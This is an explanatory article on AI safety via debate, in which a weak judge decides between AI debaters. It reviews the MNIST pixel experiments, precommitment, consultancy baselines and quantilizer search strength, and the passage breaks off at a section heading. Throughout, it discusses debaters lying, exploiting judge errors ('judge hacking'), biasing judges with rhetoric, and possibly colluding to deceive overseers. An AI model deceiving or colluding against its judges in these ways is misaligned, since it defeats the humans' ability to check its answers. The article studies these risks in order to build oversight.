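# Can a weak judge reliably identify the honest side in a debate between AI systems?

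## What is a debate between AI systems, and why might a weak judge learn from it?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to give honest answers to questions that people cannot check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue before a judge, who decides which debater won. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The method is part of research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

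Developers train language models partly on human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can recognise when others are done well even if they cannot perform them, such as a robot's backflip. In harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its objection might also be mistaken, and so might the reply to that objection. In a debate, the two systems can continue this exchange until they reach a point the person can settle.

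### The rules

In its simplest version the game goes like this:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

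The judge also needs a standard for choosing a winner. Irving and colleagues suggest picking whoever said the most useful true thing. The rules don't require either debater to defend a falsehood, so both may back the same true answer and compete over who supports it better. Many experiments instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, which makes it easy to see whether the honest side wins. In these experiments, the "honest debater" is the one assigned the correct answer, even if it would have chosen a different answer itself.

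Rewarding AI systems for being convincing could encourage them to deceive, a risk noted in the 2018 paper. To counter this, debate relies on each system's incentive to expose the other's lies. Rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest would require a definition of honesty that could be applied in advance, and nobody has one. Without it, the two could collude on statements that sound consistent but are both false.

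Debate was proposed as a training method. The judge's verdict supplies the reward, and over many rounds of self-play, in which a model argues against a copy of itself, the model gradually learns whatever wins. After training, the developer can give the user the model's opening answer without holding a debate. That answer depends on what the model has learned to say first, and only indirectly on whether any particular verdict was right. In much of the research, however, the debaters have had no debate training, and researchers measure how often the judge is correct. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and treated the judge's accuracy as a proxy for how useful its verdicts would be in training.

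### Alaska or Bali

The standard example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The judge had not thought of that, and now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

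The debate continues even if the judge feels sure. The judge might have felt sure of Bali after the opening answers and of Alaska one statement later. Nobody lists all the considerations that bear on the choice, such as the beaches, the Alaskan summer and the time of year. A full comparison would be very large, because each claim has several possible replies and each reply has several more. If a debater had ten sensible things to say at each turn, four turns would allow 10,000 different exchanges, and the judge reads only one of them.

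A single objection can be enough because Bob chose it. If he had a stronger objection to Alaska, he would have used it, so when his best one fails, the judge has evidence that the weaker ones would fail too. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur cannot evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end, and a single game between strong players is evidence about whether the opening move was good. The reasoning is strongest under optimal play, where each debater makes the best possible moves given that the other does the same. Suppose the judge can reliably compare any two destinations. If Alice names anything but the best one, Bob names a better one and wins. Alice can therefore win only by naming the best destination, so the judge never has to search for it.

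This requires Alice to stick to her answer. If she responds to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she loses, even if Hawaii is the better holiday, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. The rule keeps the debate to a single line of argument. Experiments enforce it through precommitment, where a debater states its answer before any evidence appears and cannot change it.

The reliability of the inference from one line to the whole tree depends on the debaters' skill. If Bob had never heard of expedited passports, the judge would have sent the traveller to Alaska after an orderly debate. A mismatch in skill is worse, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Self-play addresses the mismatch by using the same model on both sides, but it doesn't help when there is an objection that neither copy can find.

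### The central claim

For debate to be useful, honesty has to be the better strategy even when the debaters are evenly matched. Irving and colleagues express this as the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, they hope that two debaters playing their best will both try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that training will settle on this behavior and stay there.

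Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie depends on the question, the debaters and the judge. Lying may be harder because a liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge might learn, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. But refuting a lie can be harder when the false statement takes one sentence and the refutation takes a page, or when the judge already believes the falsehood or can't follow the refutation. The 2018 paper explicitly describes this as an empirical matter for any particular setting.

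Experiments since then have produced mixed evidence for the claim. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament among 20 versions of language-model debaters on questions about short stories. They found that the same model was more persuasive when it defended the correct answer, which directly supports the claim for one kind of task.

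*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested how rhetoric affects human judges. The researchers generated debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a cognitive bias, for instance by adding jargon, padding or logical fallacies. They did this equally often for the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect. Across 369 participants, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side whose speeches were rewritten (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six language models beforehand, so arbitrary rewrites would probably have a smaller effect. The result doesn't show that lying is easier than refuting, because an honest debater can use jargon too. But it does mean that rhetoric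 can shift verdicts regardless of the facts, and the advantage of truth has to be larger than that shift. A debater trained for thousands of rounds to win would presumably find more effective techniques than these.

### Ways for a judge to be weak

"Weak judge" covers several different handicaps, and debate may help with one and not another.

A judge can be weak because it sees less evidence than the debaters. For example, the debaters may see a whole image while the judge sees only a few pixels, or they may have read a story that the judge has not. The debaters can make up for this by showing the judge the part that matters, piece by piece, but they must not be able to fake what they show. Irving and colleagues remark that debating whether a coin landed heads is pointless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

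A judge can lack the background knowledge that an expert has. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited non-experts to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The non-experts' accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% after it, though they were still wrong about four times in ten.

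A judge can also be weaker because it reasons less well than the debaters, even when it sees the same information. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired a debater that solved 62.5% of a set of abstract logic puzzles with a judge that solved 12.5% of them. Such a judge has the whole puzzle and the proposed solution but struggles to check one against the other. More facts will not necessarily help, so the debaters have to break the problem into steps small enough for the judge to verify, and the judge has to verify them. The judge may also ignore the debate and trust its own attempt at the answer, a risk that does not arise when the judge lacks the evidence.

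Irving and colleagues wanted to study judges who think less well than the debaters. In 2018 few AI systems could think better than people at anything useful, so they used debaters who knew more than the judge instead. Many later experiments did the same. Kenton and colleagues object that superhuman AI will probably surpass people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and that experiments should reflect this. The objection seems right, because a person overseeing a very capable system would probably be weaker in all three. Success in experiments that only hide evidence from the judge does not by itself show that debate would work when the judge is also weaker in reasoning and creativity.

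### Consultancy and the measures

To test whether having an opponent helps the judge, experimenters need a comparison without one. The usual choice is consultancy, introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). A single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is correct only half the time, and the judge may ask questions. The paper presents consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the judge has only one expert and cannot trust them.

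Ordinary consultancy is a fairly easy baseline to beat, because a judge who believes every consultant scores only 50%. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposes a variant in which the AI system chooses which answer to defend. A judge who always believes the system is then right as often as the system is, so if the system is right 90% of the time, the judge is too. Since doing better than ordinary consultancy may show little about the value of debate, it is also worth comparing debate with how the judge does without help.

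This research often uses three measures. The *honest win rate* is the share of debates, or of test items, that the honest debater wins. *Judge accuracy* is how often the judge's verdict is correct. *Answer accuracy* is how often the answer a debater commits to is correct, whatever the judge decides. When two debaters defend assigned answers, one right and one wrong, the honest debater wins exactly when the judge is correct, so the first two measures are equal. Answer accuracy is uninformative in that setup because the experimenter chose the answers.

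Once debaters choose their own answers, judge accuracy and answer accuracy can differ widely. Suppose a system answers 100 mathematics questions and gets 90 right. A critic, meaning a debater that attacks the other side's answer and need not offer its own, attacks all 100 answers equally harshly. The judge is easily swayed and rejects all 10 wrong answers, but also 60 of the 90 correct ones. It is right about the 10 wrong answers it rejected and the 30 correct ones it accepted, so judge accuracy is 40%, worse than tossing a coin. Answer accuracy is still 90%, so a user who sees only the answers is well served.

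Training on this judge's verdicts might still help, because the reward favours correct answers, which win a third of the time, over wrong ones, which never win. A judge who accepted every answer would be more accurate, at 90%, but every answer would earn the same reward, so the system would learn nothing about which ones were correct.

Raw judge accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what training will do, and some researchers avoid it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) checks the trained model's answers against a reference and separately scores the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The rattled judge in the example scores about 0.22 and the judge who accepts everything scores 0, so the coefficient ranks them correctly.

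### What "reliably" would have to mean

If a judge sides with the honest debater nine times in ten, its reliability still depends heavily on which questions it gets wrong. A user might accept scattered errors, but if they cluster on questions where people hold a stubborn false belief, debate fails where people most need it. The strictest standard comes from theory. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count a debate protocol as valid only if the honest side can force the correct verdict on every possible input. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) require only that a trained system make mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases. They accept this weaker standard only for low-stakes uses, where a few errors cannot do serious damage.

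The honest side must also win against the strongest liar, and not merely the one the experimenter happened to have. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write the requirement as a chain of moves. When the true answer to a question x is yes, the dishonest debater makes statements α, the honest one replies with statements β, and the judge M must end up at 1, meaning yes:

∀α₁ ∃β₁ … ∀αₖ ∃βₖ : M(x, α, β) = 1

Whatever the liar says at each turn, the honest debater has a reply that leads the judge to the right answer in the end. An experiment tests only some of the liar's possible strategies. A high honest win rate against a clumsy liar is weak evidence about how the honest side would do against a skilled one, and self-play training in effect searches for a skilled liar.

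Finally, the result has to hold as debaters become more capable, since the aim is to supervise systems stronger than today's. Having an opponent seems to matter a good deal here. When Khan and colleagues made their consultants more persuasive, judge accuracy fell, but when they made both debaters more persuasive, it rose. That pattern assumes the debaters really oppose each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which studies how oversight changes with the capabilities of the overseer and the system being overseen, notes that more advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

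## How did a judge who saw four or six pixels recognise the honest side?

Irving and colleagues ran the first debate experiment with images instead of language, because dialogue systems in 2018 could not argue well enough. The debaters saw a whole image, and the judge saw only a few of its pixels, each of which stood in for one point in an argument. A judge that sees only a small part of the evidence is called a sparse judge. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on black. Each is 28 by 28 pixels, so six pixels make up less than 1% of the image.

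The judge was a small neural network. Before any debate, the researchers trained it to name digits from images with all but six pixels hidden. They chose the six at random from the pixels that had at least some white in them. The network gives each digit from 0 to 9 a score, called a logit, and its guess is the digit with the highest score. After training on 30,000 batches of 128 images, it guessed right 59.4% of the time. A separate judge that saw four pixels trained for 50,000 batches and reached 48.2%. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

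The researchers then froze the judge. If it had gone on learning during the debates, someone would have had to supply the right answers, which would have defeated the purpose of the test. The game itself went as follows:

1. Both debaters see the image. One has to argue for the true digit, and the other has to lie but may choose which wrong digit to claim.
2. Each debater states its digit.
3. They take turns revealing one nonzero pixel, until the judge can see six (or four).
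4. The judge scores the visible pixels. The debater whose digit has the higher score wins, and the scores of the other eight digits don't count.

Neither debater can fake a pixel, so after lying about the digit, the dishonest one can mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show. Irving and colleagues give the example of an image of a 5, which Alice claims is a 6. Alice reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, where the image does look like a 6. Bob, who is honest, reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have nothing, and the judge sides with him.

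In the experiment, a search program rather than a trained network chose each debater's pixels by trying thousands of continuations of the debate and checking how the judge would score them.

### The results

The researchers ran the game with and without precommitment. Without it, the liar doesn't name a digit in advance. The judge picks from all ten digits, and the liar wins if the pick is wrong.

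With precommitment, the program tested each of the nine possible lies for every image, and the liar won the image if any of them worked. The search is partly random, so taking the honest debater's worst result from nine single games would make the liar look stronger than it is. The researchers reduced this effect by averaging three games for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest debater's overall win rate with precommitment would have been 87.7% with six pixels and 83.8% with four, a little below the main results.

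| Pixels shown | Who moves first | Judge accuracy on random pixels | Honest win rate, no precommitment | Honest win rate, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Mean | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest debater | | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Mean | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest debater won more than half the time in every version, but only barely when the judge saw four pixels, there was no precommitment and the honest debater moved first. Precommitment made a large difference, and the order of play did too in some versions.

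### Why precommitment hurts the liar

Suppose the image is a 5, and after six pixels the judge scores the 8 at 3.0, the 5 at 2.1 and the 6 at 1.7. If the liar has committed to 6, the honest debater wins, because the 5 scores higher than the 6. If the liar hasn't committed to a digit, the liar wins, because the judge's best guess is 8.

Precommitment also changes how the honest debater can play. If it knows that the liar claims a 6, it can look for the pixels that best separate a 5 from a 6. If it doesn't know, its few pixels have to rule out nine digits at once, and the liar can steer towards whichever one they have left open. The difference comes down to the order of two conditions. Write d for the true digit, ℓ for a lie and s for the judge's final scores. Let σ be the honest debater's strategy and τ the liar's. The honest debater can force a win if:

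- without precommitment: ∃σ ∀τ ∀ℓ : s(d) > s(ℓ)
- with precommitment: ∀ℓ ∃σ ∀τ : s(d) > s(ℓ)

Precommitment lets the honest debater use a different strategy against each lie, though it must still be able to beat every one. Without precommitment, a single strategy has to keep the true digit ahead of all nine others. Any strategy that can do this also works with precommitment, so under optimal play precommitment can never hurt the honest side.

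Precommitment, the rule that stopped Alice from switching to Hawaii in the holiday debate, should help the honest debater most when it can reveal the fewest pixels, and the results fit this. The rule raised the honest win rate by 14.5 percentage points when each debater revealed three pixels, and by 25.5 points when each revealed two. Irving and colleagues see this as support for the idea that short debates can be powerful, because a debater who declares its claim in advance leaves its opponent far fewer arguments to cover.

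### The advantage of moving second

The honest debater did better in every version when the liar moved first. With precommitment, the gain was about 3 points for both four and six pixels. Without it, the gain was 17.4 points with four pixels and 14.1 with six.

Irving and colleagues use a strategy-stealing argument, a standard tool in game theory, to explain why a debater does at least as well moving second as moving first. Suppose a debater can force a win by moving first. If it moves second instead, it can ignore the opponent's first pixel and reveal the one it would have opened with. On each later turn, it again ignores the opponent's latest pixel and responds only to the earlier ones. If the opponent has already revealed the pixel the debater wants, the debater can reveal any other and continue as if the two had swapped moves. At the end, the judge sees the same set of pixels as if the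 debater had moved first, and the judge's scores don't depend on the order in which they appeared. The debater can therefore also win by moving second, and it may do better still because it doesn't have to ignore the opponent's latest pixel.

The argument applies equally to the liar and the honest debater, and it doesn't establish how large the advantage will be. Some of the gap in the table may also come from imperfect search, since the player who moves last has to look fewer moves ahead.

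The size of the gap can be informative. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model inspired by the digit game. Two debaters take turns revealing features of the world, and the judge updates a numerical estimate after each one. One debater wants the final estimate φ to be high and the other wants it to be low. If x and y are their choices, then

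max over x of (min over y of φ) ≤ min over y of (max over x of φ)

The debater who wants a high estimate chooses first on the left side of the inequality and second on the right, so it never does worse by going second. The two sides are the ends of a range, and when the speaking order is random, any answer within that range is optimal for a debater. Debaters playing perfectly may therefore end up at either end, and wherever the truth lies, at least one end is at least half the range's width away from it. Kovařík and Carey conclude that if reversing the order significantly changes the debaters' rewards, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

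The digit game records wins, not estimates, so this is only a rule of thumb here. By that rule, the version with precommitment looks much better than the version without it, which agrees with the win rates. But a small gap doesn't show that the judge is right. Kovařík and Carey also consider debates in which each feature is an independent piece of evidence. The order then makes no difference, because each debater reveals its own strongest evidence. The judge can still reach the wrong estimate if the debate ends while one side has more evidence left than the other.

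### Why the lies that worked were 8s and 9s

When the six-pixel judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the digits. In debates with precommitment, most of the false claims it accepted were that the image showed an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9.

Irving and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of the rule that debaters may reveal only nonzero pixels. An 8 has strokes in most of the places where a 5 does, plus others that close its two loops, so almost any white pixel in a 5 could also belong to an 8. The honest debater's best evidence would be a black pixel where an 8 would have a white one, but the rules don't allow it to reveal black pixels. Similarly, many 4s are open at the top where a 9 is closed, and only black pixels would show the gap. The reverse lie should be much harder. If the image is an 8 and the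 liar claims it is a 5, a single white pixel on the lower left can be strong evidence against the claim. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not report testing it by letting debaters reveal black pixels.

If this explanation is right, the judge's errors depended partly on what kind of evidence the honest side could present. A debate about a document might have a similar problem if debaters could quote passages but had no good way to show that the document never mentions something. The concentration of errors also matters for reliability, because some digits are much easier to lie about than others, and a liar that can choose its lie will choose an easy one. The overall win rate of 88.9% doesn't show this difference between digits.

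### What the rise from 59.4% to 88.9% measures

When the judge sees random pixels, it picks the right digit out of ten 59.4% of the time. With debate, the honest debater beats all nine possible lies on 88.9% of images, facing each lie in a separate contest between two digits. The headline result compares these two figures as accuracies, although they measure different things.

Having the judge choose between two digits instead of ten does not in itself make the test easy, because the honest debater has to win all nine contests. A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time in each contest, but the honest debater would win all nine for only about one image in 512. If the judge saw the same six pixels in all nine contests, the true digit would win them all exactly when it had the highest of the ten scores. On a single random set of pixels, the nine-lie test would therefore also give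 59.4%.

Debate improves on random pixels in two ways. The debaters choose the pixels, and with precommitment the honest debater can choose different ones for each lie. The results without precommitment help to separate these effects, because the judge faces the same ten-way question as in the random baseline and sees only one set of pixels per game. With six pixels, debate without precommitment raises the figure by 15.0 points, from 59.4% to 74.4%, and precommitment adds another 14.5. With four pixels, debate alone adds 11.5 points and precommitment adds 25.5. Precommitment accounts for about half of the total gain with six pixels and more than two-thirds with four.

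The gain over random pixels is still notable without precommitment, since a liar chose half of the pixels. Irving and colleagues suggest that an image is more likely to contain pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie. This is a version of their central claim for a game in which nobody can lie about the evidence. Random pixels are an undemanding baseline, though, because nobody picks them to help the judge.

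In one respect the 88.9% understates how well the judge did, because an image counts as a loss if even one of the nine possible lies beats the honest debater. The honest debater would have won about 98.8% of the individual contests if only one lie had succeeded on each lost image, and 88.9% if all nine had. The true figure is between these two, and probably nearer 98.8%, since the successful lies were concentrated on two digits. But a real liar would not pick its lie at random, so 88.9% is more relevant to whether honesty wins against a skilled opponent.

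It also bears directly on training. Irving and colleagues decided in advance which debater would be honest, and argued that if the honest side wins, honesty must be the best strategy. This holds for each image separately. No lie could beat the true digit on roughly eight images in nine, but on the rest some lie could, and a debater rewarded only for winning against a truthful opponent would learn to tell it. The experiment did not train any debaters, so it did not measure answer accuracy.

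Training on random pixels probably made the judge less accurate, because the judge then treated the debaters' carefully chosen pixels as if they were random too. A person might wonder why a debater who claims to see a 9 has shown nothing from the top of the loop, but this judge can't draw any conclusion from what a debater leaves out. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model also ignores the fact that debaters select evidence strategically.

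### Cat or dog, with one pixel each

In the digit game, every move after the opening claim is true. Ordinary arguments also contain false statements, so Irving and colleagues designed a second game that includes them, with people as the two debaters and the judge. They built a website where the debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge doesn't. One debater has to lie about which animal it is, because two people free to choose might both prefer to be honest. The debaters can say anything and can draw rectangles to point at parts of the photograph, but the judge sees these rectangles on a blank background. Each debater can reveal one pixel during the debate, and the revealed pixels are the only information the judge can be certain is true.

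If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and it isn't, Bob can reveal it and win. If he leaves it hidden, he in effect admits that she is right. The possibility of a check therefore supports many claims about color, even though each debater can reveal only one pixel.

The harder disagreements are about what the colors mean. In one example, Alice honestly says the image is a cat and marks its green eye. Bob can't admit it is an eye, so he says the animal is a dog playing in grass and Alice has marked a blade of grass. Revealing a pixel there wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it would be green whether it showed an eye or grass. Alice points out that a blade of grass would continue above or below the rectangle, where there is no green. Bob now has to deny this or invent another explanation, and each new lie has to fit with everything he has already said. Eventually the two should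 disagree about the color of a particular pixel, which Alice can reveal.

A debate may end before either side reveals a pixel. For example, in a sample debate in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Red truthfully says that the photograph shows a dog and marks a long, floppy ear. Blue marks part of the same ear and calls it the pointed ear of a cat. Red replies that the cat's head would then have to be where there is only brick. Blue says that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. Red answers that there would then be a visible edge between brick and ear, but the area is all one color. Blue then resigns.

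Irving and colleagues played the game only informally. They found it extremely difficult to lie to the judge when the players were skilled, and the honest debater usually won. They published no win rate and left formal experiments to future work, so the game is better evidence of how a debate can narrow a disagreement than of how often it does.

These wins may also not carry over to AI debaters, because they may depend partly on how hard people find it to invent a detailed, consistent lie quickly. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of a judge who asks each debater to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the image as possible. The honest debater can describe what is there while the liar struggles, so the judge can tell them apart without weighing any arguments. Irving and colleagues usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the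 liar. But an AI system might invent details as fluently as it reports them, and hesitation would then no longer help the judge identify the liar. For this reason, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* advises against a full version of the experiment without more careful design.

*The Alignment Newsletter #6* (Shah, 2018) summarised an account by someone writing as Vaniver, who had played several rounds of the game on the website. Vaniver became more optimistic about debate, but still worried that it might be succeeding only because the examples were toy problems.

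## What changes when the debaters search harder?

In the 2018 digit game, a search program chose the debaters' moves. Searching harder finds moves that the judge scores more highly. This should help the honest side when the judge's scores are accurate, but a liar can use the same search to look for the judge's mistakes. It therefore isn't obvious in advance who gains when both debaters get stronger. The 2018 experiment used a single search strength, and later experiments varied it.

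### Minimax on a small tree

Minimax is the standard way to find the best move in a zero-sum game. In a simple example with two moves, the honest debater reveals pixel A or B, and then the liar reveals pixel C or D. The invented numbers below are the judge's final score for the true digit minus its score for the liar's digit, so the honest debater wins if the number is above zero.

| | Liar reveals C | Liar reveals D |
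|---|---|---|
| Honest debater reveals A | +3.0 | −1.0 |
| Honest debater reveals B | +1.0 | +0.5 |

Minimax works backwards from the end. After A, the liar's best reply is D, which gives −1.0. After B, it is D again, which gives +0.5. The honest debater should therefore reveal B. If m(a, b) is the number in the table for moves a and b, the value of the game is

max over a of (min over b of m(a, b)) = max(−1.0, 0.5) = 0.5

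An honest debater that expected a random reply would instead compare the averages, +1.0 for A and +0.75 for B, so it would open with A and lose to a competent liar. Weak search can also hurt the liar, since a liar that replied to A at random would miss its winning move half the time. As both sides improve, the result approaches the value of the game, whichever side that favours.

That value depends entirely on the judge. If the judge mistakenly scored the bottom right cell at −0.5, both openings would lose, so the honest debater could not win however hard it searched.

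### Ten thousand rollouts per move

The real digit game is too large to work through completely. If an image has 100 nonzero pixels, the debaters can reveal six of them in about 858 billion different orders. Irving and colleagues therefore used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores part of the tree and concentrates on the moves that look promising. Before each move, the program ran 10,000 rollouts. A rollout has three steps:

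1. Starting from the current position, the program picks pixels for both sides until the judge would see all six (or four).
2. The judge scores those pixels, which settles who would have won.
3. The program updates its records for every move along the way.

After the last rollout, the debater plays the move that the program has tried most often.

Within a rollout, the program has to balance moves that have done well so far against moves it has barely tried. The paper gives this formula for choosing between them:

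U(s, a) = c · P · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is the position, meaning the pixels revealed so far, and a is a pixel the debater could reveal next. N(s, a) is the number of times the program has tried a from that position, and the sum adds these counts over every available pixel b. P is a first guess at how good the pixel is. The researchers trained no network to make such guesses, so they set P to 1 divided by the number of nonzero pixels. The constant c controls how much the program explores, and they set it to 1.

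With 100 nonzero pixels and 400 tries so far, an untried pixel scores 0.01 × 20 / 1 = 0.2, while a pixel with 19 tries scores 0.01 × 20 / 20 = 0.01. Used alone, this formula would always favour the least-tried pixel. The researchers took it from AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that adds it as a bonus to each move's average result so far. The 2018 paper gives only the bonus, but the search presumably used the sum.

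Precommitment took 27 games per image, three for each of the nine lies. At six moves a game, that comes to about 1.6 million rollouts per image for each order of play.

The program ran this search on the test images and could check any set of pixels with the actual judge. A trained debater would have to apply what it had learned from one set of images to new ones, and it would sometimes miss a good pixel because the new image was unfamiliar. The search avoids this problem because it starts afresh on every image, so Irving and colleagues describe it as modelling the limit of debaters with no generalisation error. The judge does have generalisation error, since it learned from other images.

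This makes the experiment more a test of the game than of any debater one could train. It removes blunders by both sides, including cases where the honest debater misses a refutation that exists. It also gives the liar unlimited practice against the judge it will face, which a debater would rarely have with a human judge.

### From random moves to 100,000 rollouts

A team at the third AI Safety Camp, a research programme, rebuilt the digit game and varied the search from 0 rollouts, where debaters move at random, to 100,000 per move. They used debates of 4, 6 and 10 pixels, and repeated the experiments on Fashion MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. Their search used a standard selection rule in place of the 2018 formula, and their results closely resembled the original results.

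The honest debater won more often when the judge saw more pixels and when the debaters searched more. In the six-pixel game, debaters with 100 rollouts did about as well as debaters moving at random, and the gains came with more rollouts. Win rates were somewhat lower for images of clothing. The team attributed this to the larger number of nonblack pixels, which gives a debater roughly ten times as many moves to choose from at each turn.

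The advantage of moving second was very large for weak debaters and mostly disappeared for strong ones. A small gap is compatible with the strategy-stealing argument, which shows only that moving second can't hurt under optimal play. The team conjectured that imperfect search causes most of the gap. If so, a large gap between weak debaters is weak evidence about whether the game favours truth. Kovařík and Carey's warning about speaking order concerns debaters who play perfectly.

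But the strongest settings were tested on few images. The team used 10,000 images for random play, 4,000 for 100 rollouts, 400 for 1,000 rollouts, and only 100 each for 10,000 and 100,000 rollouts. With 100 images and a win rate near 85%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so the drop in win rate between 10,000 and 100,000 rollouts could easily be noise. The data also can't rule out a second-mover advantage of several percentage points at full strength, and Irving and colleagues still found large gaps without precommitment at 10,000 rollouts.

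These experiments measured how often a debater assigned to argue honestly wins. The team pointed out that this can differ from how often a debater free to choose its answer would choose the true one. For example, the true answer might win 99.9% of debates against randomly chosen alternatives, while one particular wrong answer wins even more. A debater that chooses the answer most likely to win would then choose the wrong one.

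### An image game small enough to solve exactly

A study published in August 2026 measured these choices directly. The researchers divided each image into 36 cells and let the judge see four of them. That allows only 58,905 combinations, so they could compute the judge's response to every one and find the best moves by exact minimax. They tested 10,000 images from each of six datasets. Three datasets contained digits, clothing and small colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). The other three were "whitened" versions of the same images, from which the researchers had removed the simplest statistical differences between classes.

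The judge was again a small neural network trained on randomly chosen cells, and it was not trained further during the main experiments on search strength. One debater, the proposer, committed to a class, such as "7" or "coat". The proposer and a critic then revealed two cells each, either in pairs or alternately. The critic had no answer of its own and only tried to lower the judge's confidence in the proposer's class.

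Nobody tells the proposer which class is true or asks it to be honest. It commits to the class y that gives the largest value of

max over a of (min over b of J(y | a, b))

where a is the proposer's pair of cells, b is the critic's pair, and J is the probability that the judge gives to y after seeing all four. This formula is for the version in which each side reveals its pair at once. In consultancy, the adviser picks the class and all four cells, choosing whichever combination makes the judge most confident.

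### Quantilizers as a dial on search strength

The researchers used quantilizers to vary how hard the debaters searched. A quantilizer starts with an ordinary distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. At q = 1, it follows the ordinary distribution. As q shrinks, it approaches a maximiser, which always takes the highest-scoring action.

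Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximisers. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximiser that is told to win money on the stock market and does so without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer limits this kind of risk because it can multiply an action's original probability by at most 1/q. If q is 0.1, an action with a one-in-a-million chance rises to at most one in 100,000.

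In the image study, the ordinary distribution was a random choice of cells. A full-strength consultant takes the best of the 58,905 sets, while a weaker one picks at random from, say, the best 5,000. In debate, each player picks at random from its best few moves on each turn. The choice of class stays deterministic, because picking classes at random would lower answer accuracy for reasons unrelated to the judge.

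Quantilizing a debater weakens the moves it plays but not its foresight, because it still knows exactly how every later move will be randomised. A less capable debater in practice would probably play worse moves and have less foresight.

At the weakest setting, nobody selects evidence. The proposer commits to the class that the judge rates most probable on average across all possible sets of four cells. On digits, the judge is right 60.6% of the time from one random set, but the class with the highest average is correct 93.5% of the time. The judge can't compute this average because it sees only four cells, but a proposer with the whole image can.

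The table compares this average with full-strength search. The first column of figures shows judge accuracy, and the others show answer accuracy. The debate figures are for the version in which the players alternate single cells.

| Images | One random set | Average over all sets | Consultancy, full search | Debate, full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
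| Clothing | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

As the consultant searched harder, its answer accuracy fell on all six datasets, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. Debate accuracy stayed nearly flat, ending between 4.0 points below the average method and 1.8 points above it. At full strength, debate beat consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points.

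The consultant gets worse with more search because it needs only one misleading set of cells. Suppose an image shows a 4, and averaged over all sets the judge gives 55% to the 4 and 30% to the 9. Among 58,905 sets, there may be one that makes the judge 99.9% sure of a 9, while the best set for the 4 makes it only 99.5% sure of a 4. The consultant at full strength will then claim a 9. Winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right is called judge hacking. In debate, the proposer controls only two of the four cells, so the critic can stop it from completing a misleading set that depends on all four.

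### Is the opponent refuting lies or limiting the search?

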